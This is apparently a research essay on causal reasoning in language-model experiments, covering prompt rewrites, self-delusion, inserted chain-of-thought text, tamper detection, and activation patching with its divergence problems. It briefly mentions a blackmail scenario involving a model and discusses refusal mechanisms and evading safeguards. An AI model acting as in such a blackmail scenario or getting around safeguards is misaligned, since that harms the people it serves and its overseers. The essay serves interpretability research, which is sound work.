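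Sometimes the attribute is unclear. One response recommended bouillabaisse as a "great example" of a seafood soup but was labelled in the data as lacking positive sentiment. The first rewrite called the soup "wonderful" and the second called it "disappointing". The rewards were 0.100 for the original, 0.102 for the first rewrite and 0.051 for the second. The second rewrite restored the labelled sentiment but not the original opinion, so the large difference between the rewrites reveals little about the original response. Reber and colleagues look for such cases by reading samples and prefer datasets in which the attribute is clear.

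Length presents a similar problem. One short answer about solid-state drives listed "Smaller form factors available" as an advantage. GPT-4o lengthened the answer and then shortened it again, but the shortened version kept an added explanation that the drives are smaller than ordinary ones and suit compact devices. Lengthening raised the reward from 0.134 to 0.174, and shortening lowered it only to 0.163. Double rewriting gives an effect of 0.010, a quarter of the single-rewrite figure. Part of the reduction is probably correct, because GPT-4o also tidied the spelling and layout. But if shortened answers usually remain longer than the originals, double rewriting compares texts that differ less in length and will understate the reward model's preference for long responses. Reporting the effect per extra word would help separate these explanations.

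Double rewriting also doesn't help with simple word swaps. If a program changes "he" to "she" and then back to "he", the second rewrite is identical to the original text, so there is nothing to cancel. Any effect of the particular word "she" remains in the estimate.

### Testing several wordings of each fact

To separate the effect of a fact from the effect of its wording, a researcher needs several wordings of each fact. They could write ten paraphrases of every medical question, each with a male and a female version. Let D_k be the model's probability of a given answer for the female version of paraphrase k minus its probability for the male version. If D_k is −0.10, −0.12 and −0.08 in three paraphrases of a question, gender affects the answer largely regardless of the wording. If D_k is −0.10, +0.09 and +0.01, the apparent effect of gender depends on the phrasing.

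Averaging D_k over all questions would reveal a consistent bias for or against women. The researcher could also average D_k within each question and test whether these averages vary more than the paraphrases alone would explain. That would detect a model that favors women on some questions and disfavors them on others, effects that would cancel out in a regression coefficient. The gendered words also need to vary, or the researcher could mistake a reaction to the word "female" for a reaction to gender.

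The main uncertainty about double rewriting is whether accidental changes depend on the direction of the rewrite. Researchers could count the words, typos and factual claims in rewrites in each direction, but they would catch only the differences they thought to count. A stronger test would use texts in which a program changes one attribute at a time, so that the correct effect is known. The generated texts of Toker and colleagues come close, but changing one fact in them can also change others that depend on it, so a fair test would use only facts that don't affect the others.

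## Does the model treat inserted text as evidence?

Even an edit that changes only the intended fact can have an unintended effect, because a language model learns from text in which people had reasons for the words they chose. In the invented hospital example, a model referred fewer patients to a specialist when the note said "lady". It may have learned that older doctors use this word more often and also refer fewer patients. *Compared to What?* points out that an edit can be exact at the level of tokens and still change how the model interprets the prompt. The model treats the inserted word as evidence about who is writing and in what situation, even though the experimenter chose it and it reveals nothing about any doctor.

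In the film example, this can reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose the prompt no longer states the genre, and a network predicts the reader's verdict only from whether the review contains "terrifying". If it has learned the data perfectly, its output is 0.66 with the word and 0.58 without, so inserting the word raises the output by 0.08. Among readers, who know the genre, inserting the word into every review lowers the favourable share from 0.55 to 0.50. The 0.08 correctly measures the effect on the network's output, but it is positive only because the network treats the word as evidence of a horror film.

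### Prompts as do-queries

*A Tale of Two Structures* uses a graph of how people write to describe the problem. A context, such as a topic, causes the beginning of a text, and both cause the rest. In the paper's example, people talk about the weather 75% of the time and fairy tales 25% of the time, and they always begin with one of three equally common sentences.

| Opening | Chance that the topic is the weather |
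| --- | --- |
| "It is a sunny day" | 50% |
| "It is a lovely sunny day" | 85% |
| "It is raining" | 90% |

There are two ways to predict what follows "It is a sunny day". With c for the topic, they are

P(rest | opening) = Σ_c P(c | opening) P(rest | opening, c)
P(rest | do(opening)) = Σ_c P(c) P(rest | opening, c)

The first formula treats the opening as the speaker's choice, so the text continues about the weather half the time. The second is the back-door adjustment, with topic in place of genre. With this formula, the text continues about the weather 75% of the time, because forcing everyone to begin with the same sentence would not change what they wanted to talk about.

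A model trained on ordinary text learns the first formula. This is compatible with the earlier result that P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x) for a whole prompt and a frozen network, because that result concerns the graph from prompt to reply, where the prompt and reply have no common cause. The graph in this example describes people's writing, where the topic causes both the opening and the rest of the text. An experimenter who types "It is a sunny day" intervenes in the network's graph, but the network outputs a conditional probability from the graph of people's writing.

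*A Tale of Two Structures* suggests that this mismatch may be one reason generated text differs statistically from human text. Its experiments support this idea only weakly. If missing context were the main problem, adding context to the prompt should make the text steadily more human-like. But on one of the paper's two statistics, prompts containing a summary of the article produced less human-like text than prompts containing a few unordered keywords.

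It is also debatable whether conditioning is a mistake here. Someone who types "It is a sunny day" into a chatbot usually has a topic in mind, and the model should try to guess it. The second formula suits a researcher who picks openings at random. Similarly, if the hospital's doctors choose the word "lady" themselves, what the model infers about the doctor may be correct, and the hospital should expect that effect in practice. An auditor who wants to know the effect of the patient's gender should exclude it.

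### Conditioning on one's own actions

Conditioning is clearly a mistake when there is a hidden fact and the model itself produced the text. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with a game in which a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows which box holds the prize and always opens it, but the records don't include what the expert knew.

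Let Θ be the box with the prize and A the box that the expert opens. In the records, opening box 1 always reveals a prize, so the model correctly learns

P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = 1
P(prize | A = 1) = 1

Now the model plays the game itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it then conditions on this choice as it would on the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. The same would have happened with box 2 if it had picked that one. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

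The hidden fact Θ is a common cause of the expert's choice and the result. The model's own choice does not depend on Θ, so the arrow from Θ to A should go. That is what do() does:

P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 1/2
P(prize | do(A = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

The remedy is therefore to treat the model's own actions as interventions and everything that comes from outside as observations. After an action a and a result o, the two ways of updating are

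conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)
intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the evidence in the choice itself.

A model that treats its own choices as evidence can let them outweigh real evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice between five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Their expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Whenever a model that conditions on its own choices plays a machine, it multiplies the odds that the machine is the best one by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Losing should divide those odds by 3, so playing a machine and losing doubles them. In two of the three published runs of 20 rounds, the model settled on a wrong machine, and in one of these it played the same bad machine 19 times. With do(), it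 mostly played the best machine by the end of all three runs.

Applying the remedy to a language model is harder because the model's own words and the user's words are the same kind of token, and one function predicts what follows. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant's ordering system that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer corrects it twice, but the system returns to cheeseburgers because it treats its own earlier sentences as evidence. To avoid this, a model would have to learn separate predictions for x and do(x). Three binary words have 2³ = 8 possible histories, but marking each word as x or do(x) raises that to 4³ = 64.

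Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called counterfactual teaching. The model predicts the expert's next action and then takes an action of its own. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, reveals what they would have done at that point, and the training penalises the model if it gave that action a low probability. The expert must be available during training. No number of recordings is enough, because once the model departs from a recording, nobody knows what the expert would have done next. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

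The problem disappears if there is no hidden common cause. If a note on the table tells both the expert and the model where the prize is, the choice of box adds no information about it, and

P(O | Θ, A) = P(O | Θ, do(A))

where O is the content of the box. It nearly disappears if the rest of the text makes the hidden facts obvious. This suggests a simple precaution for experiments on prompts, which is to state the background facts that the edited words might otherwise reveal. In the film example, stating the genre was enough to make the network's average match the readers'. But the precaution works only for facts that the experimenter has thought of.

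Further training can also reduce the problem. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe a language model that predicts that Maxwell wrote a research paper. Its next prediction treats "Maxwell" as if a well-informed person had written it, so the model repeats the name with more confidence. They tested further training on a small network that had to open a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of ten switches never changed, and those of the other five were random. The network learned from experts who knew the whole code, so it predicted that the lock would open after its own guesses too.

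Douglas and colleagues then trained the network on its own games, with its failures marked as failures. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions of success and the true chances fell from 1.386 to 0.177. The network had learned only to stop treating its own guesses as evidence about the code. It still couldn't see the code, so its success rate hardly changed, as one would expect (16.3% before, 17.1% after). Chatbot developers also train models partly on the models' own outputs. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this reduces self-delusion, but they did not test a full-scale language model.

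### Inserted assertions

The same problem arises when an experimenter inserts a sentence into a model's reasoning. If the model treats the sentence as the conclusion of someone who checked the facts, it will give the sentence more weight than an arbitrary insertion should get.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* includes an experiment that bears on this question, although it had a different aim. The researchers took 240 unfinished chains of thought about which move to make on a grid and added one sentence to each. In one version, the sentence was a claim that another look at the grid showed the model's second-choice move to be correct. It included no reason and no new information about the grid. The model then had to choose immediately. In 201 cases, the inserted move differed from the one the model had originally made.

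| Probability of the original move before the insertion | Share of cases in which the inserted move became the top choice |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

For comparison, the researchers also inserted a neutral sentence that named no move and a sentence that supported the model's current choice. They concluded that the effect came mainly from the meaning of the inserted sentence, not from simply adding text.

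We would expect this result if the model took the assertion as evidence that someone had looked again. But a model that must answer at once may also repeat the last move mentioned. The neutral sentence doesn't rule this out, because it names no move. A better control would be a sentence that mentions the move without endorsing it, for example by saying that the reasoning has not yet considered it.

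### Can models detect altered text?

A model could discount an inserted sentence if it recognised the insertion, but it has no direct way to recognise one, because the same text produces the same internal values whoever wrote it. It can detect only that some text is unlikely, inconsistent or unusual in style.

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They altered half of the chains of thought, warned the models that someone might have done so, and asked whether it had happened. The models usually did only slightly better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, and often not significantly better, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning or replaced all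 of it with another model's. In early trials without a warning, accuracy was at chance.

The models were about as good at detecting changes to other models' reasoning as to their own. Napa and colleagues infer that the models detect anomalies in general, without any special sensitivity to their own style. The published examples of successful detection fit this inference. Qwen detected that one replacement chain had mixed up the labels of the answer options, and Kimi detected a deletion because the reasoning went through options A to I but skipped H.

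In another test, the researchers told the models what kind of change they had made and asked where it was. On general-knowledge questions, the models located an irrelevant inserted sentence about the Amazon rainforest in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases. For a paraphrased or deleted step, the figures were in the low single digits.

Relevance also mattered in the yes-or-no test. When the inserted sentence concerned the problem but did not follow from the reasoning, accuracy fell well below 50%. Half the texts were unaltered, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 50%. The scoring program may have lowered accuracy by counting answers in the wrong format as errors. Still, these models seem to rarely detect edits that are relevant to the problem, which are the kind researchers use most often.

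*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) examined spontaneous reactions instead. While a model answered a simple factual question, a program replaced every "the" in its answer with an unrelated word such as "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text. Cetoli ran 10,100 trials on each of 19 models and had three of these models classify all the answers by majority vote.

Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of answers included a comment that a word was out of place. Fewer than 0.1% overall included a statement that one word had replaced another. In 62% to 97% of cases, the answer became incoherent or fixated on the odd word. The comments usually gave an innocent explanation, such as a typing error by the user. One answer included an apology for having written "Rowboat" and an explanation of what the model had meant to say.

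Cetoli also measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave each token it wrote. For all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after a replacement was 0.06 to 0.54 higher than in a normal answer. The largest rise was in gpt-oss-20B, which commented on the odd word in only 13% of its answers. Qwen2.5-14B commented most often, but its surprisal rose by only 0.18. Cetoli concludes that being perturbed by a replacement and remarking on it are different capacities.

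The surprisal figures are weak evidence of any kind of detection, though. Garbled text makes the next word harder to predict for any language model. The baseline is also an average over a whole normal answer, and the words just after "the" may be less predictable than that average even in a normal answer. Measuring surprisal just after "the" in unaltered answers would show how much of the rise is due to the replacement.

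In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) studied how a model decides whether a word was its own. Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but forced the answer to be a random word, such as "bread". In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say it, and the model typically called the word an accident.

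Lindsey then repeated the test, this time adding a pattern associated with the forced word to the network's internal values while it processed the sentence. The model called the word an accident less often and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the pattern for a different random word did not have this effect. The right pattern did not have it either if Lindsey added it only after the forced word, during the question about it. The model's judgement therefore depended partly on internal values computed before the word appeared, not only on rereading the text.

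Lindsey interprets these values as something like a prior intention. A more modest reading is that the added pattern made the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" became a plausible answer. Either way, the model's reply about the word depended on whether it fitted what came before. Lindsey also asked the model directly, whereas the comments in Cetoli's benchmark were unprompted, and most models made them in fewer than 15% of their answers.

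### Reporting an edit and being influenced by it

All these tests depend on what a model reports. To an experimenter measuring an edit's effect, it matters more whether the edit's oddness changes the answer. A model might discount a strange sentence without mentioning it, which would fit the weak effects of off-policy insertions in the blackmail scenario. Or it might report the sentence and follow it anyway.

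In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used harmless questions of taste, such as whether the model prefers independent or blockbuster games, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in seven phrasings. They then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn of the conversation. They separately recorded whether the model went back to its usual preference (resistance) and whether, when asked afterwards, it said that someone had inserted text (detection).

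Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and raised no false alarms on unaltered text. Across all eight models and all conditions, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). The table shows how often Opus 4.5 did one without the other.

| Place of the insertion | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
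| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

The resistance in this experiment may have nothing to do with the inserted text being odd. A model that consistently tends to choose independent games may return to them because of that tendency, even if it treats the inserted text as its own. Wang and colleagues found much less resistance to inserted text that supported the model's usual choice, but that comparison does little to separate these explanations, because resisting such text would mean abandoning an answer that the model had given seven times out of seven.

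Their restyling test is more informative. They had other models rephrase the inserted text, changing its style but keeping its position and arguments. This multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, by 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. It had no consistent effect on resistance. For text that opposed Opus 4.5's preference, two versions of the analysis imply that restyling changed the log-odds of resistance by about −0.22 or +0.04. At least for matters of taste, an unfamiliar style can make Claude models more likely to report an insertion without making them less likely to follow it.

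This does not settle the matter for reasoning, where a sentence can be odd because it doesn't fit the argument, whatever its style. An experiment on reasoning would need to vary the content and the oddness of the inserted sentence independently. For each position in a chain of thought, researchers could prepare one sentence with a claim that supports a particular answer and one neutral sentence. They would write two versions of each, one to which the model assigns a high probability at that point and one to which it assigns a low probability, and have people check that both versions mean the same thing. These invented figures illustrate how often the model might give the answer that the claim supports.

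| Inserted sentence | Likely version | Unlikely version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 40% | 40% |
| Claim | 70% | 55% |

The claim raises the rate by 30 points in the likely version but only 15 in the unlikely one, so oddness halves its effect. The neutral sentences are necessary because strange text might change the answer regardless of its content.

The researchers should ask about insertions in separate runs of the same texts, because asking can change the models' behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that warning models in advance increased detection, resistance and false alarms. If the claim's effect halved but the models almost never reported an insertion, the oddness would be influencing them without their reporting it. If they often reported the unlikely version but the claim kept its full effect, they would be detecting the oddness without discounting the claim.

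A different test would show whether a model treats inserted text as evidence about the world. Researchers could ask who wrote an obscure paper whose author the model can't identify, and insert as the answer a name drawn at random from a list of plausible candidates. They would then ask about the authorship again and compare the probability that the model gives to that name before and after the insertion. A random name carries no information about the author. If the probability rose, the model would have treated the name as evidence, provided that there was no similar rise in a control where the text mentions the name without attributing the paper to that person.

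## Does intervening inside the network avoid the problem?

Researchers can avoid strange text by leaving the prompt unchanged and setting values inside the network. The hidden layers are variables in the network's causal model, so do() applies to them as it does to the input. The most common method, activation patching, replaces some internal values in one run with values from another.

*PatchLens* (2026), which explains such techniques to non-experts, gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher records the model's internal values for the first prompt, then runs the second and replaces the values at one layer and one word with the recorded ones. If the model now answers "Paris", those values were enough to change the answer. If it still answers "Rome", the information that distinguishes the prompts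 must be somewhere else. Researchers usually repeat this for many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

Both prompts are ordinary sentences, so the model never receives the out-of-distribution inputs that removing words produces. But the patched run combines internal values from two prompts, and that combination may never occur in an ordinary run.

### Testing for a simpler causal model

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses patching to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose a network correctly adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y and then adds z, and that a certain group of units, L, holds S. The test for the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) is as follows.

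1. Run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3), but set S to its value for (4, 5, 6), which is 9. The result is 9 + 3 = 12.
2. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), but set L to the values it had for (4, 5, 6).
3. Check whether the network also outputs 12.

Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. If L held only x, and the network added the other numbers separately, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If L held the full total, the output would be 15. If the network and the algorithm agree for every pair of inputs, L has the same causal role as S. In practice, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the share that agree as the interchange intervention accuracy.

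Editing the inputs can't show that a network adds x and y first, because a network that adds y and z first gives the same total for every input. Reading the internal values without changing them isn't enough either. Geiger and colleagues describe a network with three hidden units that hold x + y, x + y + z and z, where the output copies only the middle one. Reading the first unit gives x + y, but overwriting that unit doesn't change the output.

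They applied the method to networks that judge how two sentences are logically related. A BERT model that answered 88% of the questions correctly carried out parts of the algorithm used to generate the correct answers. A network with 46% accuracy showed no sign of that algorithm.

The result of such a test depends on how many units the researcher swaps. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* reduced a layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 units to 256 and compared the predictions of the full and reduced networks under matching interchange interventions. The predictions agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

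### Why patching leaves the natural distribution

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that patching can produce unnatural internal values even when every replacement value is natural. Suppose that a layer has two units, and that their values for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, two points on its edge are (r, 0) and (0, r). A patch that takes the first coordinate from the first point and the second from the other gives (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

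√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

so it lies outside the disc. This does not happen for every pair. If one draws both points evenly at random from the disc, about 9% of patches land outside it.

Grant and colleagues also prove that a set of values is safe from this problem only if it contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes qualify. This condition is essentially positivity, applied to a network's internal values instead of the variables in a dataset.

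They then measured the problem for three common methods.

| Method | What replaces the original values |
| --- | --- |
| Mean-difference patching | The original values plus the average difference between two kinds of input |
| Sparse autoencoder | An approximate reconstruction of the original values from a few learned features |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | A mixture of values from two runs, swapped along directions that training has chosen to produce the outputs a hypothesis predicts |

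Grant and colleagues tested the first two methods on Llama 3 8B and repeated an earlier DAS experiment on a language model with 7 billion parameters. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points in one cloud must move to match another cloud. For all three methods, the replaced values were further from the natural ones than a comparable set of natural values was. They call this divergence and stress that it does not by itself make a method's conclusions wrong.

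### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless for many purposes if the later layers do not respond to it. If the next layer multiplies the values h by a matrix W, and the patch adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh

and nothing after that point changes. The same is true if later layers use only the sign of a value and the patch changes only its size.

Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive for natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. In their example, four internal values feed three units:

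unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network adds up the three units and assigns the input to class A if the total is positive, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and mean-difference patching adds this vector to a B state to turn it into an A state.

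| State | h₁ to h₄ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, case 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

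The patch changes the classification in both cases. In case 2 it works through unit 1, which is also active in a natural A state. In case 1 it works only through unit 3, which is never active in a natural state, so we learn nothing from its success about how the network normally recognises an A.

As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched state to the nearest mixture of the two natural A states. The total falls to zero, and they conclude that the divergence had caused the original effect. But the nearest mixture is the average of the two A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network doesn't classify as an A. The patched state from case 2, which used an ordinary pathway, moves to the same point and fails too, so the check cannot distinguish the two cases.

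A patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a context value that favours it. The patched state from case 1 switches to C when the context value exceeds 0.75, whereas natural states switch only above 1.25. An experimenter who tested only low context values would not notice the difference.

They therefore recommend that researchers report how much divergence their interventions introduce and repeat the interventions in different contexts. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) follows both recommendations. For its strongest patches, which it treats as outside the natural range, it interprets only the order of the effects, not their size.

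*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) adds a control by intervening at two neighbouring positions in the text that a Gemma 3 model was processing. Both interventions moved the internal values about equally far from normal, but the effect on the model's stated confidence was specific to one position. General disruption therefore can't explain the result, but a hidden pathway still could, because it might also be specific to one position.

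### Keeping the replaced values natural

Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for DAS. After a swap, the hypothesis implies what value each variable in the algorithm should have. The researcher collects natural runs in which the variables have those values, averages their internal states and penalises DAS for producing something far from this average:

total loss = behavioural loss + ε × distance from the average natural state

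where ε sets the strength of the penalty. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. On a small network with artificial data, they used the penalty in place of the behavioural loss. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was at least as high (0.999 against 0.997).

They also tested whether the directions that DAS had found in one group of classes worked in another. Across 30 training runs on artificial data, runs with more divergence tended to have lower accuracy on the new classes, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy. The runs also differed in their training objective, which could have affected both divergence and accuracy. The penalty also pulls towards an average of natural states, which may itself be unnatural, as it was in the three-unit example. Grant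 and colleagues acknowledge that hidden pathways may remain even when divergence is reduced.

Another approach is to change the internal values along the shape that the natural values form. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The internal values for the seven possible answers lay in order around a loop. When they moved the values from one day to another in a straight line, the values left the loop, and the probability jumped between days that are not adjacent. On some tasks, unrelated words became more likely than any single answer of the right type near the middle of the straight path. When they moved the values along the loop, the probability passed smoothly through the days in between.

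This is good evidence that unnatural internal values can produce unnatural outputs in a real language model. However, the remedy requires a concept whose values have a known order and many natural examples. Days and ages meet these requirements better than a concept such as whether a user is lying.

### Compensation by later layers

A hidden pathway can make an intervention seem to confirm a false hypothesis. An earlier study, *The Hydra Effect*, found that an intervention can also make an important component look unimportant. The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter language model 1,209 prompts about facts and replaced the output of one attention layer, which moves information between words, with its output for other prompts. They then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the word that was the model's top prediction before the replacement.

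After the replacement, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late layers of another type, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, lowered it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Disabling a middle layer that normally contributes 10 points may therefore lower the final score by only about 3.

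A simple model shows how extreme this can be. Let x = u in an ordinary run, and let

y = x + f(x, u)

where f is 0 if x = u, and u otherwise. In an ordinary run, x supplies the whole of y. But after do(x = 0), the backup function f supplies u instead, and y does not change. The intervention correctly shows that disabling x makes no difference to the output, but a researcher who concluded that x contributes nothing in ordinary runs would be wrong.

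### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use Pearl's three levels to work out which claims about a network's internals the evidence supports. Their main example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request.

| Level | Finding | What it supports | What it does not support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Association | A layer's values predict whether the model refuses | One can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
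| Intervention | Replacing the values changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will work against new ways of evading the model's safeguards |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model gave harmful help, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in this run | The change would work for other prompts |

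A successful patch shows that a component is sufficient to change the behaviour, but not that it is necessary or that no other component could do the same. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could interpret roughly half as claiming more than the evidence supports. That count depends on how one reads common verbs. For example, they treat "encodes" as potentially a counterfactual claim, although many researchers may use it more loosely.

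They also describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a single run of a network without randomness, because a researcher can disable a component and run the same prompt again. Interpreting the result is harder. If the output stays the same, a later layer may have compensated, and if it changes as expected, a hidden pathway may be responsible.

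### Reproducing the effect of a prompt change

Internal interventions are particularly useful when a prompt influences a model in ways that its reasoning doesn't mention. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) studied two small reasoning models that judged whether the writer of a personal story was in the wrong. Including the user's opinion that the writer was in the wrong lowered the accuracy of a Gemma 4 model from 76.2% to 72.6% and that of a DeepSeek model from 72.3% to 62.5%. Of the 500 responses searched from each model, only 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek explicitly acknowledged the suggestion.

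To find out where in the network the suggestion had its influence, they took a finished response and compared the probabilities that the model gave to each next token with and without the suggestion in the prompt. They then trained a small additional network, F, to edit the internal values halfway through the model:

new value = h + F(h)

The aim was for the model to give the probabilities that belong to one prompt while it was processing the other. They measured success by

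recovery = 1 − (distance after editing / distance before editing)

where distance is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. For DeepSeek, the edits recovered 47.8% of the difference. When Im and colleagues instead trained F to reproduce the internal values that belong to the other prompt, it matched those values better but recovered only 20.4% of the difference in output. For Gemma, this kind of training could even increase the difference. Coming closer to natural internal values thus does not guarantee more natural behaviour.

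F can make any edit that produces the right output, so it could use hidden pathways. Im and colleagues therefore used F only to suggest which positions in the text mattered, then tested those positions with activation patching, using real values from the other prompt. The most important positions were in the question, which immediately follows the suggestion, and in filler tokens such as spaces, line breaks and punctuation. Patching both groups recovered 16.2% of the difference for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. Across their tests, patching the chosen positions recovered about 2 to 8 times as much as patching the same number of random ones.

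Adding the suggestion to the prompt had already shown that it changed the models' answers. Patching showed that part of this effect passed through tokens that a reader of the reasoning would ignore. More than 80% of the difference remained unexplained, perhaps partly because patching did not remove the suggestion from prompts that contained it, so the model could still use it directly while processing the response. The experiment also kept the response fixed, so it did not measure the effect on what the model would write by itself.

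### How often does divergence mislead?

Like input edits, internal interventions can create combinations that never occur naturally, and they can change more than the experimenter intends. For example, the values from the Eiffel Tower prompt may carry information about France, ironwork and tall buildings as well as about Paris. In a blog post, Stanford AI Lab treats input edits as the simplest case of the same method, with only two variables, the input and the output.

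Grant and colleagues showed that divergence can mislead, but not how often it does. In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful patches worked for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by adding their own hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' ordinary answers stayed the same. Liu and Chen could then switch a pathway off and repeat a patch to determine whether the patch had depended on it.

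The distance between patched and natural values was a poor warning sign of misleading successes. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures placed a misleading success farther from the natural values than a genuine one only 21% to 46% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A remedy that only reduces this distance may therefore leave the worst cases in place.

DAS was especially vulnerable to this problem. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task in models with the more easily detectable kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. They had designed the pathways to have strong effects, so these figures don't measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary models. In GPT-2, penalising DAS for unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of such successes from at least 98.5% to below 5%.

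Another test works without knowing where the hidden pathways are. It restricts every later unit to the range of values it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the evidence for the patched answer disappears. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods depended heavily on activity outside the normal range, and none did with plain activation patching. The main exception was a version of DAS that was not allowed to use the most obvious directions. About 30% of that version's successes on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B showed signs of a hidden pathway.

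The low figures are reassuring but not conclusive. On the pathways Liu and Chen had added, the test caught 80% to 94% of misleading successes when individual units left their normal ranges, but at most 2.6% when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. The models were also fairly small, and the tasks had only two possible answers.

A more direct test would compare patched runs with natural runs that should be equivalent. In the addition example, setting L to its value for (4, 5, 6) while the input is (1, 2, 3) should have the same effect as entering (4, 5, 3). Both runs should output 12, and if the patch uses the ordinary mechanism, the units after L should have the same values in both. For language models, researchers could look for ordinary prompts that match each patched run in the relevant facts, then use the conclusions from patching to predict the model's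 answers to new prompts. Divergence would be misleading researchers in practice if these predictions failed more often when the later layers had behaved differently in the patched and natural runs, and would be mostly harmless for these purposes if they failed equally often. The test is impossible where no equivalent prompt exists, which is also where positivity fails for edited text.
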